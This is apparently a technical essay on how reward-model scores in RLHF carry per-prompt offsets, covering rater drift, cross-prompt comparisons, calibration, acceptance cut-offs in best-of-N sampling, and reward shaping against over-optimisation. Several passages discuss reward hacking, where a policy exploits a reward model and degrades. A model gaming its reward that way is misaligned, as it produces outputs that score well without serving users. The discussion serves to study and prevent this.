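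The gap between two groups of raters also depends on the type of content. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), a study of ratings of AI-generated images, found that South Asian raters flagged several violent and explicit images that other raters missed. Generation Z raters flagged more biased images than older groups did, but age made no large difference for violent or explicit ones. A single constant per group therefore cannot remove the gap.

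Averaging over people with different thresholds also changes the scale. Suppose half of the raters have a threshold of −1 on prompt B and half have a threshold of 3. If they see B1 alone, 95% of the lenient raters and 27% of the strict ones accept it, which is 61% overall. If they see B2 alone, 39% accept it overall. The log-odds of these rates are 0.45 and −0.45, a gap of 0.9, but comparisons of B1 with B2 by any of these raters would give a gap of 2. A loss that combines labels with comparisons, as Safe RLHF's does, then has to fit two different gaps with the same pair of numbers.

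The problem is worse when different people judge different prompts. If the strict raters judged all of B and the lenient ones all of A, B's scores would be 4 lower for that reason alone. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, one company supplied the annotators for the non-English data and another supplied the rest. The non-English annotators gave hedged preferences more often, perhaps because of their training or because the prompts were easier. Acceptability labels collected this way could give each language its own zero. Assigning raters to prompts at random, where their languages and skills allow it, prevents this.

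Even the same person's standard changes over time. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million blind votes on Chatbot Arena, where users can vote that both answers are bad. They used only pairs of models whose versions never changed. Between May 2023 and August 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes on the same pair rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The rise also appeared within individual voters and remained after controls for the language, content and difficulty of the prompts. In 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend, so the zero point moved even though comparisons between the models stayed stable.

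For fourteen pairs that voters judged often in both years, the share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. In the outside-option model, that corresponds to subtracting roughly 0.5 from every answer's reward. An answer that 62% of raters would have accepted in 2023 would have a reward of zero in 2024.

Site-wide, "both are bad" votes made up 19.4% of all votes in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024, although a typical model from the later month would be expected to score about 78% against one from the earlier month. People's standard for an acceptable answer seems to have risen about as fast as models improved. A zero based on that standard therefore behaves partly like an average of recent models' answers, the kind of reference point that an acceptability judgement was supposed to replace.

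Most of this drift affects all models at once, so it can be measured. When Chen and colleagues estimated each month's change from other models' pairs and subtracted it, the average trend for a model fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. A developer can do something similar by including the same stored answers in every new batch of labels and moving the zero back by the change in those answers' log-odds of acceptance. This corrects for raters becoming stricter overall, but it doesn't show whether they are stricter about medicine than about poetry, because each stored answer belongs to a single prompt.

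## Comparing scores across prompts

Developers often put answers to different prompts on one scale, such as when they keep the highest-scoring part of a training set, look for prompts that a model handles badly, divide a sampling budget between prompts, or report a model's average reward. The choice of reference point can reverse the result.

In the running example, the human answer to prompt B has a reward of 0.5. Suppose an expert replaces it with a better answer that scores 3.0, while the human answer to prompt A still scores 3.5.

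| | Raw reward | Minus the prompt's mean | Minus the prompt's demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| A2 | 3 | 0 | −0.5 |
| A3 | 2 | −1 | −1.5 |
| B1 | 2 | 2 | −1 |
| B2 | 0 | 0 | −3 |
| B3 | −2 | −2 | −5 |
| Higher of A1 and B1 | A1 | B1 | A1 |

Subtracting the prompt's mean reward shows how far an answer improves on the model's usual answer. By this measure, B1 scores 2 and A1 scores 1. Subtracting the demonstration's reward instead shows how close an answer comes to a human's. A1 then scores 0.5 and B1 scores −1, so raters would prefer A1 to the human answer 62% of the time and B1 only 27% of the time. The ranking changes because the model's usual answers to B are so far below the expert's that even a large improvement falls short.

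The raw scores also rank A1 first, but that order depends on the arbitrary offsets. The order in the last column depends on the new human answer to B. With the original answer, B1 led by 1.5 to 0.5.

### Filtering training data

Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, combined five public preference datasets into UltraMix. They scored every response with a public reward model and dropped the pairs in which the rejected response scored higher than the chosen one. That step compares responses to the same prompt, so it doesn't depend on the zero point. They then kept a pair only if its chosen response scored above a percentile of its own dataset, the 80th for a dataset of code and the 25th for the other four. Using a separate percentile for each dataset removes the effect of any constant shared by the whole dataset, but per-prompt offsets still affect which prompts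 are kept within it.

The resulting dataset had 170,000 pairs and a different mix of tasks from TuluDPO, its largest source. Information-seeking questions fell from 48.6% of the data to 28.5% and reasoning from 19.0% to 5.8%, while mathematics rose from 5.3% to 24.8%. Elsewhere the paper puts TuluDPO at 38% information seeking and 17% mathematics, so the change may be smaller. The other datasets and the filters on prompt quality and difficulty caused some of the change. A percentile cut-off would also shift the mix in this direction if the reward model happened to give open-ended questions low offsets, because it would remove good answers to them along with bad ones.

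Djuhera and colleagues corrected the mix by hand. They first added 17,000 mathematics and code pairs, requiring only that the chosen response outscore the rejected one, and a Llama model's average over 14 benchmarks rose from 54.2 to 55.4. They then added 3,000 information-seeking and reasoning pairs, and the average rose to 56.0, compared with 54.0 for training on TuluDPO. Applying a separate cut-off to each task category would have preserved the mix from the start.

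They also found that chosen responses tend to score higher when the prompt is better written, and suggested that poor prompts lead to poor answers. A reward model that gave well-written prompts a higher offset would produce the same pattern, so the rewards alone aren't enough to distinguish the two explanations.

### Dividing a sampling budget

Some methods that look like comparisons across prompts need no common zero. Raman, Asi and Kale (2025), in *AdaBoN*, divide a fixed number of samples among a batch of prompts so that best-of-N sampling gains as much reward as possible. They draw a few responses to each prompt, estimate the distribution of its rewards, and give each remaining sample to the prompt with the largest expected gain:

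```
gain(x) = E[ max( best reward so far, reward of a new sample ) ] − best reward so far
```

Adding C(x) to the prompt's rewards raises both terms by C(x), so the gain stays the same. Suppose sampling has produced A2 and B2 so far, and that each prompt's three responses are equally likely. One more sample for A improves on A2 by 1 with probability 1/3, so the expected gain is 0.33. For B the expected gain is 0.67, so B gets the next sample whatever the offsets are.

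The unit of the rewards still matters. B's rewards are spread more widely than A's, perhaps because its answers differ more in quality, or perhaps only because raters judge them more consistently. Either way, the method sends more samples to B. In tests on 50 batches of prompts, Raman and colleagues found that the method generally did better than an equal split, and won up to 70% of the time on some batches.

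Another approach is to stop sampling a prompt when the next response would cost more than it is likely to gain. Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025), in *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, take this rule from the economist Martin Weitzman. If each sample costs c, sampling stops once the best reward reaches a level τ that satisfies:

```
E[ max( 0, r − τ ) ] = c
```

Adding 10 to the prompt's rewards raises τ by 10, so the rule passes the shift test. But the developer has to estimate the reward distribution, and an assumption about its shape can make the zero matter again. For example, the paper considers an exponential distribution, which starts at zero and gives τ = μ·log(μ/c), where μ is the mean reward and c is the cost of each sample. With a mean of 1 and a cost of 0.1, τ is 2.3. If every reward were 10 higher, τ should be 12.3, but the formula would give 51.7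 and sampling would almost never stop. For language models, Kalayci and colleagues therefore measure rewards relative to the 99th percentile of each prompt's own distribution. Their method matched best-of-N sampling with 15% to 35% fewer responses.

### Weak prompts and average rewards

Kalayci and colleagues also compared the median rewards of 100 prompts, using one language model and one reward model, and found wide variation. A developer who sorted those prompts by median reward to find the ones the model handles badly would get a mix of prompts with poor answers and prompts with low offsets. Subtracting the model's own mean reward on each prompt doesn't help, because every prompt then averages zero. The reference answers have to come from another source, such as people or a stronger model. In the running example, the model's average answer scores 0.5 below the demonstration on A and 3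 below it on B, so B is the prompt to work on.

Comparing two models by average reward is safe when both answer the same prompts, but riskier when the prompts differ. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) ranked language models by the average reward of their answers on Chatbot Arena, now called Arena. Users there write their own prompts and each vote compares two models, so the averages for different models cover largely different prompts. With an ordinarily trained reward model, the ranking correlated at 0.54 with the ranking from human votes. When they weighted the training pairs to improve this ranking, the correlation rose to 0.63. On nine other splits of the models, the median correlation rose from 0.83 to 0.95.

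Offsets average out if each model gets a random selection of prompts. If the offsets have a standard deviation of 2, the typical error they cause in a model's average is 0.2 after 100 prompts and 0.06 after 1,000. They don't average out if people ask one model mostly about code and another mostly for advice. Averaging the score difference between the two answers in each vote would remove the offsets altogether, but the averages would need adjusting for the strength of each model's opponents.

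### Do raw levels carry information?

Because one network scores every prompt, raw levels can reflect real quality, which is probably why centring made Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's selections worse.

Sun and colleagues offer theoretical support. They assume that the true reward is a smooth function of their numerical description of the prompt and response, and conclude that a network trained on enough comparisons recovers this function up to a single additive constant. But their theorem bounds the average error over pairs from the same distribution as the training pairs. If the two responses in each training pair share a prompt, the theorem covers only differences within prompts, so scores may still not be comparable across prompts.

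A developer can test a particular reward model against independent quality ratings. Write m(x) for the average reward of a prompt's answers and fit this regression to answers from many prompts:

```
rating = a + b · [ r(x,y) − m(x) ] + c · m(x)
```

The coefficient b shows how much a difference in reward within a prompt is worth in rating points, and c shows the same for a difference between prompts. If c is about zero, the levels carry no useful information and the developer should subtract them. If c equals b, raw scores are as informative across prompts as within them. In between, the best linear score keeps part of the level:

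```
score = [ r(x,y) − m(x) ] + (c/b) · m(x)
```

In the running example, this gives A1 a score of 1 + 3c/b and B1 a score of 2, so A1 ranks higher only if c is more than a third of b. The precision of c depends mainly on the number of prompts, and noisy estimates of m(x) bias c towards zero. Raters must also apply the same standard to every prompt. Fitting c separately within and between topics is worthwhile because levels that track quality among coding questions may not track it between code and poetry.

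*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recommends a calibration layer that converts rewards into probabilities, for uses such as choosing which model should handle a request. A layer that receives only the reward can't correct per-prompt offsets. If it gives higher probabilities to higher rewards, it will give A1 a higher probability than B1 even if B1 is better. To correct the offsets, the layer also needs the prompt or a reference reward for that prompt.

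### Asking raters to compare answers to different prompts

Raters could supply the missing comparisons between responses to different prompts. Sun and colleagues propose picking two prompts at random, showing raters one response to each, and asking which response is better. They argue that this also produces more accurate labels, since responses to different prompts tend to differ more in quality and larger differences are easier to judge.

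They prove that the expected share of correct labels is at least as high for pairs of responses from different prompts as for pairs from the same prompt. The proof assumes that every response has a true reward on a scale shared by all prompts. It also assumes that the rewards of each prompt's responses follow a symmetric, single-peaked distribution, with the same shape for every prompt but a centre and width that can vary. Finally, it assumes that the chance of a rater picking the better response depends only on the difference in true reward, and rises with that difference at a diminishing rate.

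Suppose, for example, that rewards are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 within each prompt, that prompt averages also have a standard deviation of 1, and that raters follow the Bradley-Terry model. Raters then label 72.5% of same-prompt pairs correctly and 77.8% of cross-prompt pairs. (The paper gives 67.5% for the same-prompt case, but its own formula for the distribution yields 72.5%.)

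Sun and colleagues used an existing reward model instead of human raters to supply noisy labels for 40,000 pairs of responses from each of six language models, on two public sets of prompts. They trained new reward models on these labels, used them to pick the best of 500 responses, and scored the chosen responses with the original reward model. Training on cross-prompt pairs led to higher-scoring responses. The advantage was largest when the two responses to a prompt were close in quality, and it shrank when they were the best and worst of ten. Randomly drawn pairs were about as close as the deliberately similar ones, which suggests that the method would help in ordinary use.

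Selecting the best of 500 responses to one prompt doesn't depend on that prompt's offset, so the experiments can't show whether the learned offsets were right. The labels came from the original reward model's raw scores on different prompts, so the experiments treated whatever offsets that model had as correct. The results support using cross-prompt comparisons to learn better rankings within each prompt, but they don't show that such comparisons find a common zero.

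In *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges*, Bansal, Suvarna and colleagues (2024) showed annotators two responses to different prompts and asked which better answered its own instruction. The responses were Reddit summaries and answers to general requests for help. When both responses had won, or both had lost, against another answer to their own prompt, annotators still picked a winner 71% of the time and called the rest ties. The table shows how often two annotators agreed.

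| | Same prompt | Different prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 69% | 62% |
| Requests for help | 70.1% | 68.8% |

People agreed less often across prompts on both datasets, although more accurate labels should make them agree more often. The human study had only 2,000 comparisons, so the gap for requests could easily be due to chance. The gap for summaries suggests that people find it harder to compare answers across prompts, even when the difference in quality is the same. That would violate the theorem's assumption that accuracy depends only on the difference in quality.

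Annotators also compared responses that had won on their own prompt with responses that had lost on theirs. They failed to prefer the earlier winner in 48% of cases and preferred the loser in 19%. Bansal and colleagues take this as a sign that preferences depend on context. Such reversals would also occur if all responses were scored on a common scale, because a response can win against a terrible one or lose to an excellent one. For example, A2 loses to A1 but still beats B1 on raw scores, 3 to 2.

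### Whether such comparisons identify the offsets

If one Bradley-Terry model describes comparisons both within and across prompts, a cross-prompt vote measures a difference between offsets:

```
P(A1 beats B1) = σ( [ r(A1) + C(A) ] − [ r(B1) + C(B) ] )
```

Suppose a response to prompt A has a raw reward of 4, a response to prompt B has a raw reward of 2, and votes between them split evenly. C(B) must be 2 higher than C(A). The standard error of this estimate is about 0.2 with 100 votes and 0.5 with 16. Linking 1,000 prompts takes at least 999 such pairs and leaves one constant undetermined for the whole dataset. A network that learns from similar prompts would need far fewer votes on each pair.

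The meaning of these offsets depends on the question raters answer. A rater who is asked which response better answers its own instruction may prefer a perfect reply to a trivial question over a partial reply to a difficult medical one. The same rater might choose the medical reply if asked which response did its user more good. With the first question, the offset includes the rater's expectations for each prompt, much as it does with an acceptability threshold.

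Answers to very different prompts are also hard to compare. Bansal and colleagues give the example of comparing an answer about cooking fried rice with one about stealing a neighbour's wifi, where a rater's attitude to harm may outweigh everything else. They suggest comparing answers only across similar prompts. If no chain of comparisons connects cooking to computer security, the scores for each topic include a separate additive constant that the data don't determine.

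Training a policy directly on cross-prompt comparisons requires a change to DPO, because the offset β·log Z(x) no longer cancels. Bansal and colleagues use the joint probability p(x,y) of the prompt and response in place of the response's probability alone:

```
β · log( p(x,y) / p₀(x,y) )  =  β · log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )  +  β · log( p(x) / p₀(x) )
```

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it can replace β·log Z(x). Training raises or lowers a prompt's probability under the model to fit how raters compare answers to that prompt with answers to other prompts. When trained on comparisons from ChatGPT, this method beat DPO by 5.2 percentage points in win rate against reference summaries and by 3.3 points on requests for help. ChatGPT also judged the results, which may have favoured the method.

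### When an offset attaches to a format

An offset can also cause errors within a single prompt. *Removing Prompt-template Bias in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Shi et al., 2025) describes training data in which every response follows the format its prompt requests. If raters only compare technical articles with other technical articles, their choices don't show how much reward the format itself should get. The network may then learn a high offset for the format instead of the prompt. When a policy answers a request for an advertisement with a technical article, that offset gives the article an unfair advantage over real advertisements.

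In one example, a user asks for an advertising phrase about healthy eating. An ordinary reward model gives a technical article −3.01 and an advertisement −3.15. To correct such errors, Wang and colleagues add a second output to the network, C(x), which reads only the prompt and learns to predict the average reward of its responses. The training loss gets a penalty with a small coefficient η:

```
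penalty = η · { [ r(x,chosen) − C(x) ]² + [ r(x,rejected) − C(x) ]² }
```

The reward used to train the policy is then r(x,y) − C(x). With this method, the advertisement scores −4.19 and the article −5.76, so the order is right.

The subtraction can't have changed that order, since C(x) is the same for both responses. The penalty's effect on r itself must be responsible. Writing M for the midpoint of the two rewards and D for the difference between them, the penalty equals:

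```
η · { 2 · [ M − C(x) ]² + D²/2 }
```

The first part makes C(x) follow the midpoint, so a score of zero after subtraction means "as good as the average response in the training pairs". The second part pulls the two rewards together. With the paper's η of 0.05, the optimal difference between them is about 2.1 even when one response always wins, which limits predicted preferences to 89%. This probably explains some of the accuracy loss that Wang and colleagues report as a limitation.

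The method moved the average rewards of different formats closer together, as intended, but the reward model's accuracy on a benchmark of ordinary chat comparisons fell from 89.7% to 74.0%. Accuracy rose by about 3 points on safety and on reasoning, but the ordinary model had scored only 31% and 52% on these, and guessing would score 50%. Policies trained with the method alone scored 2.98 out of 10 on a test of conversation, compared with 3.09 for ordinary training. Adding a correction for response length raised the score to 3.67. The method also treats differences between the average rewards of prompts as bias, so it discards any real differences in quality too.

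### Scores from two reward models

Two reward models can differ in the unit of their scores as well as in their offsets. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) compared 27 models by how often each ranked a pair correctly, a measure that doesn't depend on offset or unit. It did not compare the average score difference between good and bad answers across models, because each model has its own scale.

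Reward models can disagree even when only their final layers differ. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten such models on top of the same frozen language model. *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (2024) also used ten, and reports a median variance of at least 3.81 in the rewards they gave to the same response. With that variance, two of the models would typically differ by about 2.8.

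A developer can put two reward models on a common scale with a set of comparisons and a set of reference answers. For each model, first find the factor k that best predicts the raters' choices on the same held-out pairs:

```
P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = σ( k · [ r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂) ] )

calibrated score = k · [ r(x,y) − r_ref(x) ]
```

Suppose raters agree with one model's ranking of two answers 73% of the time when its scores differ by 2, and with another model's ranking 73% of the time when its scores differ by 1. Their scaling factors, k, are then 0.5 and 1. If the first model scores an answer 6 and the reference answer 2, the calibrated score is 0.5 × (6 − 2) = 2. If the second scores the same two answers 1.5 and 0.5, the calibrated score is 1 × (1.5 − 0.5) = 1. The calibrated scores can be compared as predictions that raters would prefer the answer to the reference 88% and 73% of the time. Both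 models must score the same reference answers, and k may need a separate estimate for each kind of task.

Calibration doesn't make the models agree about which answers are better. In both ten-model experiments, the reward difference between the accepted and rejected responses also varied from model to model, and offsets alone can't explain that variation.

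## Setting a threshold for a good-enough answer

Satisficing means accepting an answer that meets a standard instead of looking for the best one. The economist Herbert Simon described human decisions this way in 1956, and *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) applies the idea to language models. It argues that a higher harmlessness score adds little once an answer is harmless enough, so a developer can require a minimum score and put the remaining effort into other goals.

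A hard threshold sorts answers into those that pass and those that fail. A soft threshold, which researchers call a saturating transformation, is a training reward that flattens above the standard for a good-enough answer, so improving an already good answer adds little reward. With either kind, the developer has to know where the standard lies on each prompt's scale.

### One cut-off on raw scores

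Accepting every answer with a raw reward of at least τ is the same as applying a different standard to each prompt:

```
r(x, y) ≥ τ    is the same as    r(x, y) − r_ref(x) ≥ τ − r_ref(x)
```

In the running example, the original human answers to prompts A and B have rewards of 3.5 and 0.5. The table shows how strict a raw cut-off of 1 is on each prompt.

| Prompt | Reward of the human answer | Cut-off relative to it | Chance that an answer at the cut-off beats it |
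|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.5 | −2.5 | 8% |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 62% |
| B, with 10 added to its rewards | 10.5 | −9.5 | Under 0.01% |

*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* nevertheless uses a raw cut-off as its example. Its harmlessness reward model gave scores from −36 to 0, and more than 90% of the responses scoring −12 or higher were harmless. The paper adds that a suitable threshold isn't particularly hard to find in practice. But the 90% is an average over prompts. The rate could be 99% on half the prompts and 81% on the other half, and a different mix of prompts would give a different average.

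A single cut-off is easier to defend for a classifier trained on safety labels, because the labels fix the level of its scores. *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps* (2026) rescaled the scores of one such classifier, Llama Guard 3, to run from −1 to 1. The share of responses that GPT-4 judged safe rose steeply as scores approached 0 and levelled off at about 90% above 0. Raising the cut-off beyond 0 would therefore do little to reduce the roughly 10% judged unsafe.

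With a reward model trained on comparisons, a percentile of each prompt's own rewards can serve as the standard. Kalayci and colleagues convert their benchmark κ, the 99th percentile, into an acceptance rate:

```
acceptance rate = min( 2 · σ( r(x, y) − κ(x) ), 1 )
```

Sampling stops when the best answer so far reaches a target rate. With a target of 0.9, the rule accepts answers up to 0.2 below the benchmark, and with a target of 0.6, up to 0.85 below it. Compared with ordinary best-of-N sampling, the method saved more samples at stricter targets. An offset raises the reward r and the benchmark κ equally, so the rule passes the shift test. But about one answer in a hundred reaches the benchmark on any prompt, even if all the model's answers are terrible. The rule is therefore useful for deciding when more sampling isn't worthwhile, but it can't establish that an answer is acceptable.

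### False acceptances in best-of-N sampling

Using the score to test whether an answer is acceptable requires a zero based on human judgement, such as the one the outside option provides. Rho and Lee tried this in their simulation with film reviews. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 270M, a very small language model from Google, to write positive reviews and had it continue the openings of existing ones. They then trained a reward model on 10,000 simulated choices, each of which allowed picking one of two continuations or rejecting both. They treated the sentiment classifier's score as the true score and counted a continuation as acceptable if that score was positive.

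For each of 1,000 test prompts, Rho and Lee generated N continuations and picked the one with the highest estimated reward. They counted a false acceptance when the chosen continuation had a positive estimated reward but a negative true score. False acceptances rose from 104 at N = 1 to 210 at N = 32, although the average true score of the chosen continuations also rose.

Both can happen because prompts differ in difficulty. More samples improve the selected answer when the model usually writes acceptable answers to a prompt, but when it almost never does, each extra sample is another chance for the reward model to overrate a bad answer. Suppose all the answers to a prompt are bad and the reward model gives 5% of them a positive score. The chance that at least one of N answers gets a positive score is 1 − 0.95^N, which is 5% for one sample, 56% for 16 and 81% for 32.

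### Raising the cut-off with the number of samples

Rho and Lee compensate by raising the cut-off as N grows. Let F(τ) be the share of answers to hard prompts that score τ or less. If the samples are independent, all N of them score τ or less with probability F(τ)^N. The rule sets this equal to the probability that a single answer scores zero or less:

```
F(τ)^N = F(0)

F(τ)   = F(0)^(1/N)
```

If F(0) is 0.95 and N is 16, then F(τ) = 0.95^(1/16) ≈ 0.997, so the cut-off is the 99.7th percentile of scores on hard prompts. The chance that at least one of 16 bad answers passes is then 5%, the same as for a single bad answer with a cut-off of zero.

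In the experiment, the cut-offs were 0.26 for 4 samples, 0.60 for 16 and 0.75 for 32. The system generated 16 answers and accepted the best one if it scored above 0.60. Otherwise, it generated 16 more and accepted the best of all 32 if it scored above 0.75. If that answer also scored too low, the system could abstain. The table compares this procedure with two others that use a cut-off of zero.

| | Best of 32, cut-off 0 | Two batches of 16, raised cut-offs | Two batches of 16, cut-off 0 |
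|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable, passed | 1,539 | 1,053 | 1,510 |
| Unacceptable, passed | 210 | 63 | 225 |
| Acceptable, failed | 74 | 548 | 73 |
| Unacceptable, failed | 177 | 336 | 192 |
| Acceptable share of those that passed | 88.0% | 94.3% | 87.0% |

Raising the cut-offs reduced false acceptances by 70%, from 210 to 63, while the mean true score fell only from 0.486 to 0.466. That mean presumably includes the best answer on prompts where no answer passed, since higher cut-offs should have raised an average over accepted answers alone.

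The 70% figure overstates the improvement, because the system also accepted far fewer answers. The share of accepted answers that were unacceptable fell by about half, from 12.0% to 5.6%. The raised cut-offs blocked about three acceptable answers for every false acceptance they prevented, which may be worthwhile for medical advice but not for film reviews.

Using two batches with the cut-off left at zero reduced the average time per prompt from 7.98 to 6.16 seconds, because the system often stopped after the first batch, but it did nothing to prevent false acceptances.

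### How far to trust an extreme cut-off

Rho and Lee report 1,000 test prompts, but the counts for each method total 2,000, so the percentages are safer to use than the counts. The test was also small, with one tiny language model and one simple quality, sentiment, held to the same standard for every prompt.

The calibration also has a weakness, because it leaves out the prompts where false acceptances are most likely. To find hard prompts, Rho and Lee generated 150 answers to each of 500 prompts and applied a statistical test to the estimated rewards. With their settings, a prompt counts as hard only if at most one of its 150 answers gets a positive score. A prompt therefore doesn't qualify if the reward model overrates several bad answers to it.

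F(0) was therefore at least 0.993 in the experiment, well above the 0.95 in the worked example. This put the cut-off for 32 samples at about the 99.98th percentile or higher. Even if all 500 prompts had been hard, at most about 16 of the 75,000 scores would have been above it. A cut-off estimated from so few scores could easily change with a different set of scores.

Checking twice also weakens the guarantee. With F(0) = 0.95, a set of bad answers has a 5% chance of passing the first check, and the second check raises the overall chance of passing to 7.4%. A developer who wants to keep the overall chance at 5% has to make each check stricter.

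A more basic problem with extreme cut-offs is that a reward model may rank answers well in general but badly at the very top. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) points out that best-of-N sampling depends mostly on the top of the range. With 64 samples, nearly half of the winners come from above the 99th percentile. The paper proposes measuring the tail excess, which is the average true quality of answers above a given percentile minus the average for all answers. This is the gain in quality a developer gets from using that percentile as a cut-off.

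The tail excess can be negative. In one test, a reward model scored answers to math problems without seeing the problems. The top-scoring 1% of answers were correct 3.1 percentage points less often than the average answer, so a cut-off at the 99th percentile would have been worse than choosing at random. When the reward model also saw the problems, the top 1% were correct 5.4 points more often than average.

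Such failures seem to be uncommon. Gui and colleagues examined 65 pairs of a task and a reward model in public data, and the few failures they found were all in code generation. Before using a strict cut-off, a developer can check it by having people label a sample of the answers that pass.

### The log-sigmoid of the centred score

Soft thresholds apply during training. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues call an answer good if a rater would prefer it to a reference answer for the same prompt. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability of this is σ(r − r_ref). They want a policy that gives the starting model's answers, reweighted by how likely each is to be good:

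```
target(y|x)  ∝  π₀(y|x) · P(good | x, y)^(1/β)
```

With β = 1, this is the distribution of the starting model's answers given that the answer is good. KL-regularised training on a reward u multiplies each starting probability by exp(u/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. This gives the target if exp(u) equals P(good), so the reward to train on is:

```
u(x, y) = log P(good | x, y) = log σ( r(x, y) − r_ref(x) )
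```

To see the effect, take one answer that beats the reference 99% of the time and another that beats it 99.9% of the time. Few people would notice the difference if the reference is already good. With β = 1, training multiplies the odds of the better answer relative to the other by these factors:

| | Beats reference 99% | Beats reference 99.9% | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centred score | 4.60 | 6.91 | exp(2.31) = 10 |
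| Log-sigmoid of centred score | −0.0101 | −0.0010 | exp(0.009) = 1.01 |

The slope of the log-sigmoid equals the probability that the reference would win. The slope is 0.98 for an answer 4 points below the reference, 0.5 at the reference and 0.02 for an answer 4 points above it. Training therefore concentrates on prompts where the answers are still poor.

Wang and colleagues tested the method separately on helpfulness and harmlessness, using Anthropic's public conversation data. They trained a small PaLM 2 model with PPO and varied the strength of the KL penalty. For helpfulness, they set the reference at the 85th percentile of the starting model's rewards, and for harmlessness they used variations of "I can't answer that". Whether judged by a larger reward model or a prompted PaLM 2 model, the transformed reward gave higher win rates than the raw reward at every KL divergence from the starting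 model.

The PaLM 2 results are better evidence than those from the larger reward model, which learned from the same preference data as the reward model used in training. The evaluation with the larger model also counted an answer as a win only if it scored above a high percentile of the starting model's answers, which is close to what the transformation optimises for.

The transformed reward produced fewer answers with very low or very high rewards. It also reduced two tendencies that raw rewards encouraged: formatting answers as lists and telling users to consult a professional such as a therapist or lawyer.

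Neither part of the method helped on its own in the helpfulness task. Centring alone changed nothing, and applying the log-sigmoid to raw rewards did worse than using them unchanged, because the arbitrary offsets then determine which prompts saturate. In the running example, the log-sigmoid shrinks the gap between A1 and A2 from 1 to 0.03, but the gap between B2 and B3 only from 2 to 1.43. Prompt A would then have almost no influence on training, although nothing in the raters' choices justifies that.

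### Preference As Reward

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, leave out the logarithm. Their method, Preference As Reward (PAR), compares each new answer with M answers from the starting model:

```
PAR reward = (1/M) · Σ σ( r(x, y) − r(x, yₘ) )
```

This is the predicted share of those M answers that the new one would beat. The policy begins as a copy of the starting model, so its centred scores begin near zero, where the sigmoid is steepest.

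Fu and colleagues trained Gemma 2 2B with PPO and had DeepSeek-V3 compare the trained model's answers with the starting model's on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark. The win rates below are corrected for answer length.

| Training reward | After one pass through the data | At the best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0.1% | 70.5% |
| Log-sigmoid, 85th-percentile reference | 47.6% | 72.2% |
| Rescaled by the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 69.0% |
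| PAR | 70.8% | 69.4% |

PAR didn't improve the best result that training could reach, but it stopped the policy from deteriorating afterwards. This helps when a developer has no reliable judge for deciding when to stop. Training on the raw reward collapsed partly because the KL penalty was very weak, with a coefficient of 0.005. In another test, Fu and colleagues found that a stronger penalty also reduced the problem.

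A weak penalty also undoes much of the saturation. Lowering β from 1 to 0.005 raises the factor between the 99% and 99.9% answers from 1.01 to about 6, for both the log-sigmoid and the sigmoid.

The experiment gave the sigmoid and the log-sigmoid different references, so the table doesn't show that the sigmoid is the better function. With the same reference, the two would have almost the same slope at scores well above it. If a prompt's rewards have a standard deviation of 1.5, the log-sigmoid's reference, the 85th percentile, is about 1.6 above the mean. This makes its slope at high scores nearly five times as large as it would be with the mean as its reference. The higher reference may explain much of the deterioration, and testing both functions with the same reference would show whether it does.

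The experiments support centring. Sigmoid-like functions did worse when applied to the raw reward than to the centred reward, and one reference answer per prompt worked about as well as ten.

Fu and colleagues also compared the reward model's predictions with DeepSeek-V3's verdicts. The two agreed fairly well until the predicted win rate reached 80%, which corresponds to a centred score of 1.4. Beyond that, the actual win rate dropped suddenly. A developer can use the same comparison to decide where the reward should flatten.

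### Matching the reward of demonstrations

Rita, Strub and colleagues (2024), in *Countering Reward Over-optimization in LLM with Demonstration-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, train the policy to get the same reward as a demonstration d for the same prompt:

```
training reward = − [ r(x, y) − r(x, d) ]²
```

The offset cancels here too. But the training reward peaks at the reference and falls beyond it, so the policy gets less reward for doing better than the demonstration than for matching it. The table shows how much the training reward changes when an answer's centred score rises by 2. The scale of each column depends on the KL penalty, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful.

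| Rise in centred score | Raw | Log-sigmoid | Sigmoid | Minus squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 to −2 | 2 | 1.89 | 0.10 | 12 |
| −2 to 0 | 2 | 1.43 | 0.38 | 4 |
| 0 to 2 | 2 | 0.57 | 0.38 | −4 |
| 2 to 4 | 2 | 0.11 | 0.10 | −12 |

The sigmoid rewards improving a terrible answer as little as improving an excellent one. The log-sigmoid and the squared distance both reward improvements to terrible answers the most.

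Rita and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B to write positive film reviews. With the raw reward and no KL penalty, the policy got nearly the highest possible reward, but a language model judging the reviews rated them close to zero for naturalness. Training the policy to match the demonstrations' reward avoided this. A carefully chosen KL penalty did too, but finding it took many training runs.

On summaries of Reddit posts, the demonstrations had an average reward of 4.14 and the matched policy reached 4.17. But the policy's summaries averaged 138 tokens and the demonstrations only 40, so answers with similar rewards can still be very different. When Rita and colleagues also trained the policy to match the demonstrations' length, its average length fell to 39 tokens. Training on the raw reward caused no obvious harm in this task, so the evidence that matching prevents over-optimisation comes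 mainly from the film reviews.

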